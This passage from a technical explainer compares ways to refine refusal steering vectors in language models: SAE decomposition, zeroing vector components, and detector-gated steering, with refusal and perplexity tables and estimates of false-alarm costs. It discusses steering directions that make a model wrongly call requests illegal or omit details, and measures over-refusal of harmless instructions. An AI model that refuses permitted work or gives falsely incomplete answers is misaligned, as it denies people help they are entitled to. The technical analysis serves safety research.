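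However, a reply can be harmless without being a refusal, and the ratings don't measure over-refusal. The winning version was also a simpler one, with no limit on how far the rates can move from those of general text. Of its ten most influential features, four were active on safety-related content or on phrases such as "I cannot provide a". The other six were active on phrases like "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", so the vector may have made the model more cautious or polite in general.

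### An SAE trained on steering vectors

These methods all need an SAE that someone has trained on the right layer. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, from September, instead train a very small one on the differences that make up a steering vector:

1. Record the activation at every token of two sets of replies.
2. Pair each activation from the first set with the most similar one from the second, and subtract. Similar activations often come from similar words, so the subtraction should mostly leave the difference in context.
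3. Train an SAE with 16 features on these differences, with about four active on each. The decoder has no constant term, so every reconstructed difference is a sum of the 16 decoder directions with no negative weights.
4. Steer with each direction on ordinary instructions, and ask a language model to describe how the replies change.
5. Use language models to discard directions that are irrelevant, duplicated or badly described.

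The method was tested on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, at two layers each. One dataset contrasted biomedical answers with general ones, and the other contrasted very unsafe replies with safe ones. From the unsafe replies, the method found separate directions for subjects such as hacking, explosives and grooming. It also found directions that made the model claim a request was illegal or leave out the details requested.

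The vector points toward unsafe replies, but part of it promotes refusal. Step 4 describes each direction by what it does during steering, so a direction that represents illegality could fit this description if it makes the model treat an ordinary request as illegal. The harm features in Gemma 2 2B that triggered refusals seem to have worked similarly. Removing the refusal-related part changed how the models responded to harmful requests, mainly at the earlier layer, which suggests that it influences refusal. Hiramatsu and colleagues note that an engineer could add these directions instead of removing them, but they did not test this.

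Their main measure is consistency. They steer the model on 128 instructions, have a language model name the concept that steering added to each reply, and compute the average similarity of those names. The new directions were more consistent than the mean difference in seven of the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer.

Part of the gain in consistency comes from the filtering rather than the SAE. Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the 16 SAE directions with 16 randomly picked differences and filtered them the same way. Some of these survived in seven of the eight combinations, and in five of those seven they were more consistent than the mean difference. Averaged over the seven, consistency was 0.24 for the mean difference, 0.30 for the random differences and 0.42 for the SAE directions, so by this measure filtering accounts for about a third of the gain. The SAE also produced more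 usable directions, with 36 surviving the filter compared with 13 of the random differences.

Singular value decomposition, a simpler method, scored about as well as the SAE with 16 dimensions. With 128 dimensions on one combination, the SAE gave 33 usable directions, compared with 11 from singular value decomposition. The SAE is therefore most useful for making fine distinctions, such as finding separate directions for different kinds of harm.

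A direction can score very well on consistency without being specific. One that makes the model talk about hacking whatever the user asks would do so, as would one that makes it refuse everything. Hiramatsu and colleagues also steered strongly, with vectors about as long as the activations. For a deployer, the method's main attraction is that it works at any layer without a published SAE. But it needs far more data than a mean difference, with 8,192 prompts and replies sampled from each dataset, and many calls to language models.

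### Deleting most of a vector's numbers

Another way to refine a vector is to set many of its numbers to zero. Cheng and colleagues used the gradients from their circuit analysis to estimate how strongly each number in a refusal vector affects the steered reply, then zeroed those with the weakest influence. They could zero about 85% of the vector's numbers for Gemma 2 2B, 88% for Qwen3 8B and 96% for Llama 3.2 3B and keep most of the steering effect.

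The table shows how often the models refused 200 harmless instructions with the shortened mean difference. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues deleted the same share of numbers either by size, smallest first, or at random.

| Model | Share deleted | Refusals, weakest influence deleted | Refusals, smallest deleted | Refusals, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 83.7% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 12.5% |
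| Qwen3 8B | 87.8% | 100% | 92.5% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 96.5% | 34% | 3.5% |

Deleting the smallest numbers works nearly as well in Gemma and Qwen3, so an engineer could get most of this result without computing gradients. But once 99.7% of the numbers were deleted, Llama refused only 4.5% of the instructions.

The vector with fewer numbers disturbed the model more, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of general text. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

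| Model | No steering | Full vector | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.84 | 17.63 | 20.07 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.45 | 11.45 | 13.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.99 | 15.79 | 17.85 |

The full vector raised perplexity by 4.8 in Gemma, and the shortened one raised it by 7.2. Shortening the vector also made the increase about 50% larger in Llama and nearly doubled it in Qwen3. Deletion therefore makes the vector smaller but not more specific, at least on this measure.

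This makes sense if the model represents features as directions spread over many numbers, with each number contributing to many features. The numbers this method deletes therefore don't correspond to the traces of topic or style that an engineer would want to remove. Deleting them may also remove components that had been cancelling unwanted effects. An SAE filter is better suited to the task because it removes or weakens whole directions. Cheng and colleagues were trying to make the models refuse harmless instructions, so their test can't show whether deletion changes the balance between wanted and unwanted refusals.

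### Switching refusal on with a detector

A gate leaves the refusal vector as it is and decides when to add it:

h' = h + g·a·v

The gate g is 1 when a detector flags the request and 0 otherwise. Probes tend to be better at detecting than steering, while mean differences tend to be better at steering, so an engineer could use a probe for g and a mean difference for the steering vector v.

The 2024 version by Lee and colleagues used two vectors, both first principal components but computed from different data. For the refusal vector v, they combined 100 harmless instructions with 100 openings that refuse or comply, and used only the activations from the openings. For the detection vector c, they contrasted 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, covering 45 categories, with harmless ones, and averaged the activations over every token of each prompt. They then ran a search to choose the layer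 for the check, the threshold θ, and whether a match had to be above or below it.

In its basic form, their check compares the activation with its own projection onto c, which is equivalent to

g = 1 if |cos(h, c)| > θ, and 0 otherwise

Developers can combine rules so that a model refuses a request if it matches either adult content or social stereotypes. They can also reverse a rule so that a legal assistant refuses everything except legal questions.

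Cosine similarity ignores the length of the activation, which can be a weakness. In the toy example, take c = (1, 0) and θ = 0.7. The harmful activations (2.5, 2) and (3.5, 0) have cosines of 0.78 and 1, so both open the gate. The harmless activation (0.5, 1.5) has a cosine of 0.32 and doesn't, but the other harmless activation, (1.5, 0.5), has a cosine of 0.95 and does. No threshold on the cosine separates harmful from harmless here, because (1.5, 0.5) has a higher cosine than (2.5, 2). A probe that labels an activation harmful when its first coordinate is above 2 would classify all four correctly.

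Later work has used other detectors. O'Brien and colleagues' safety classifier and the SAE-based gate in *REINS* each removed most of the over-refusal that constant steering caused.

### When the detector errs

If a gate misses a harmful request, the model replies as if there were no steering, while flagging a safe request applies the full refusal vector. In Lee and colleagues' method, one such false alarm keeps the vector on for the rest of the reply.

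O'Brien and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how often each happens. On WildGuard, Phi-3 Mini refused 6.0% of safe prompts without steering, 68.4% with constant steering and 9.1% with the gate. If the prompts that the gate flagged were typical, it flagged a share x of the safe ones, where

68.4·x + 6.0·(1 − x) = 9.1

This gives x ≈ 5%. For unsafe prompts, the refusal rates are 58.3%, 96.0% and 85.9%, and the same calculation gives about 73%. The true shares may differ because the classifier probably flags prompts that the model would often refuse anyway.

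With a gate that flags 73% of unsafe prompts, even a perfect refusal vector would raise refusals only to about 89%, because the model would still answer many of the prompts that the gate missed. To raise refusals further, the engineer would have to lower the gate's threshold or find a better detector.

Because most requests are safe, a gate with a 5% false alarm rate can steer more safe requests than unsafe ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 requests are unsafe. The gate would flag about 73 of them and about 495 safe ones, so nearly nine in ten of the requests it steers would be safe. If steering makes the model refuse 68.4% of those safe requests, it would wrongly refuse about 340, most of which it would otherwise have answered. Everyday requests would probably set off fewer false alarms than WildGuard's safe prompts. Even so, a deployer with a good gate has reason to look for a specific vector.

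Lee and colleagues use a simple on-off switch but note that more complex rules are possible. A graded gate, which would make the strength a depend on the detector's confidence, might reduce the harm from false alarms because borderline requests would be steered less. When the strength is small, halving it would cut the added loss on ordinary text to about a quarter. The effect on over-refusal would need a separate test, because refusal can rise sharply over a narrow range of strengths.
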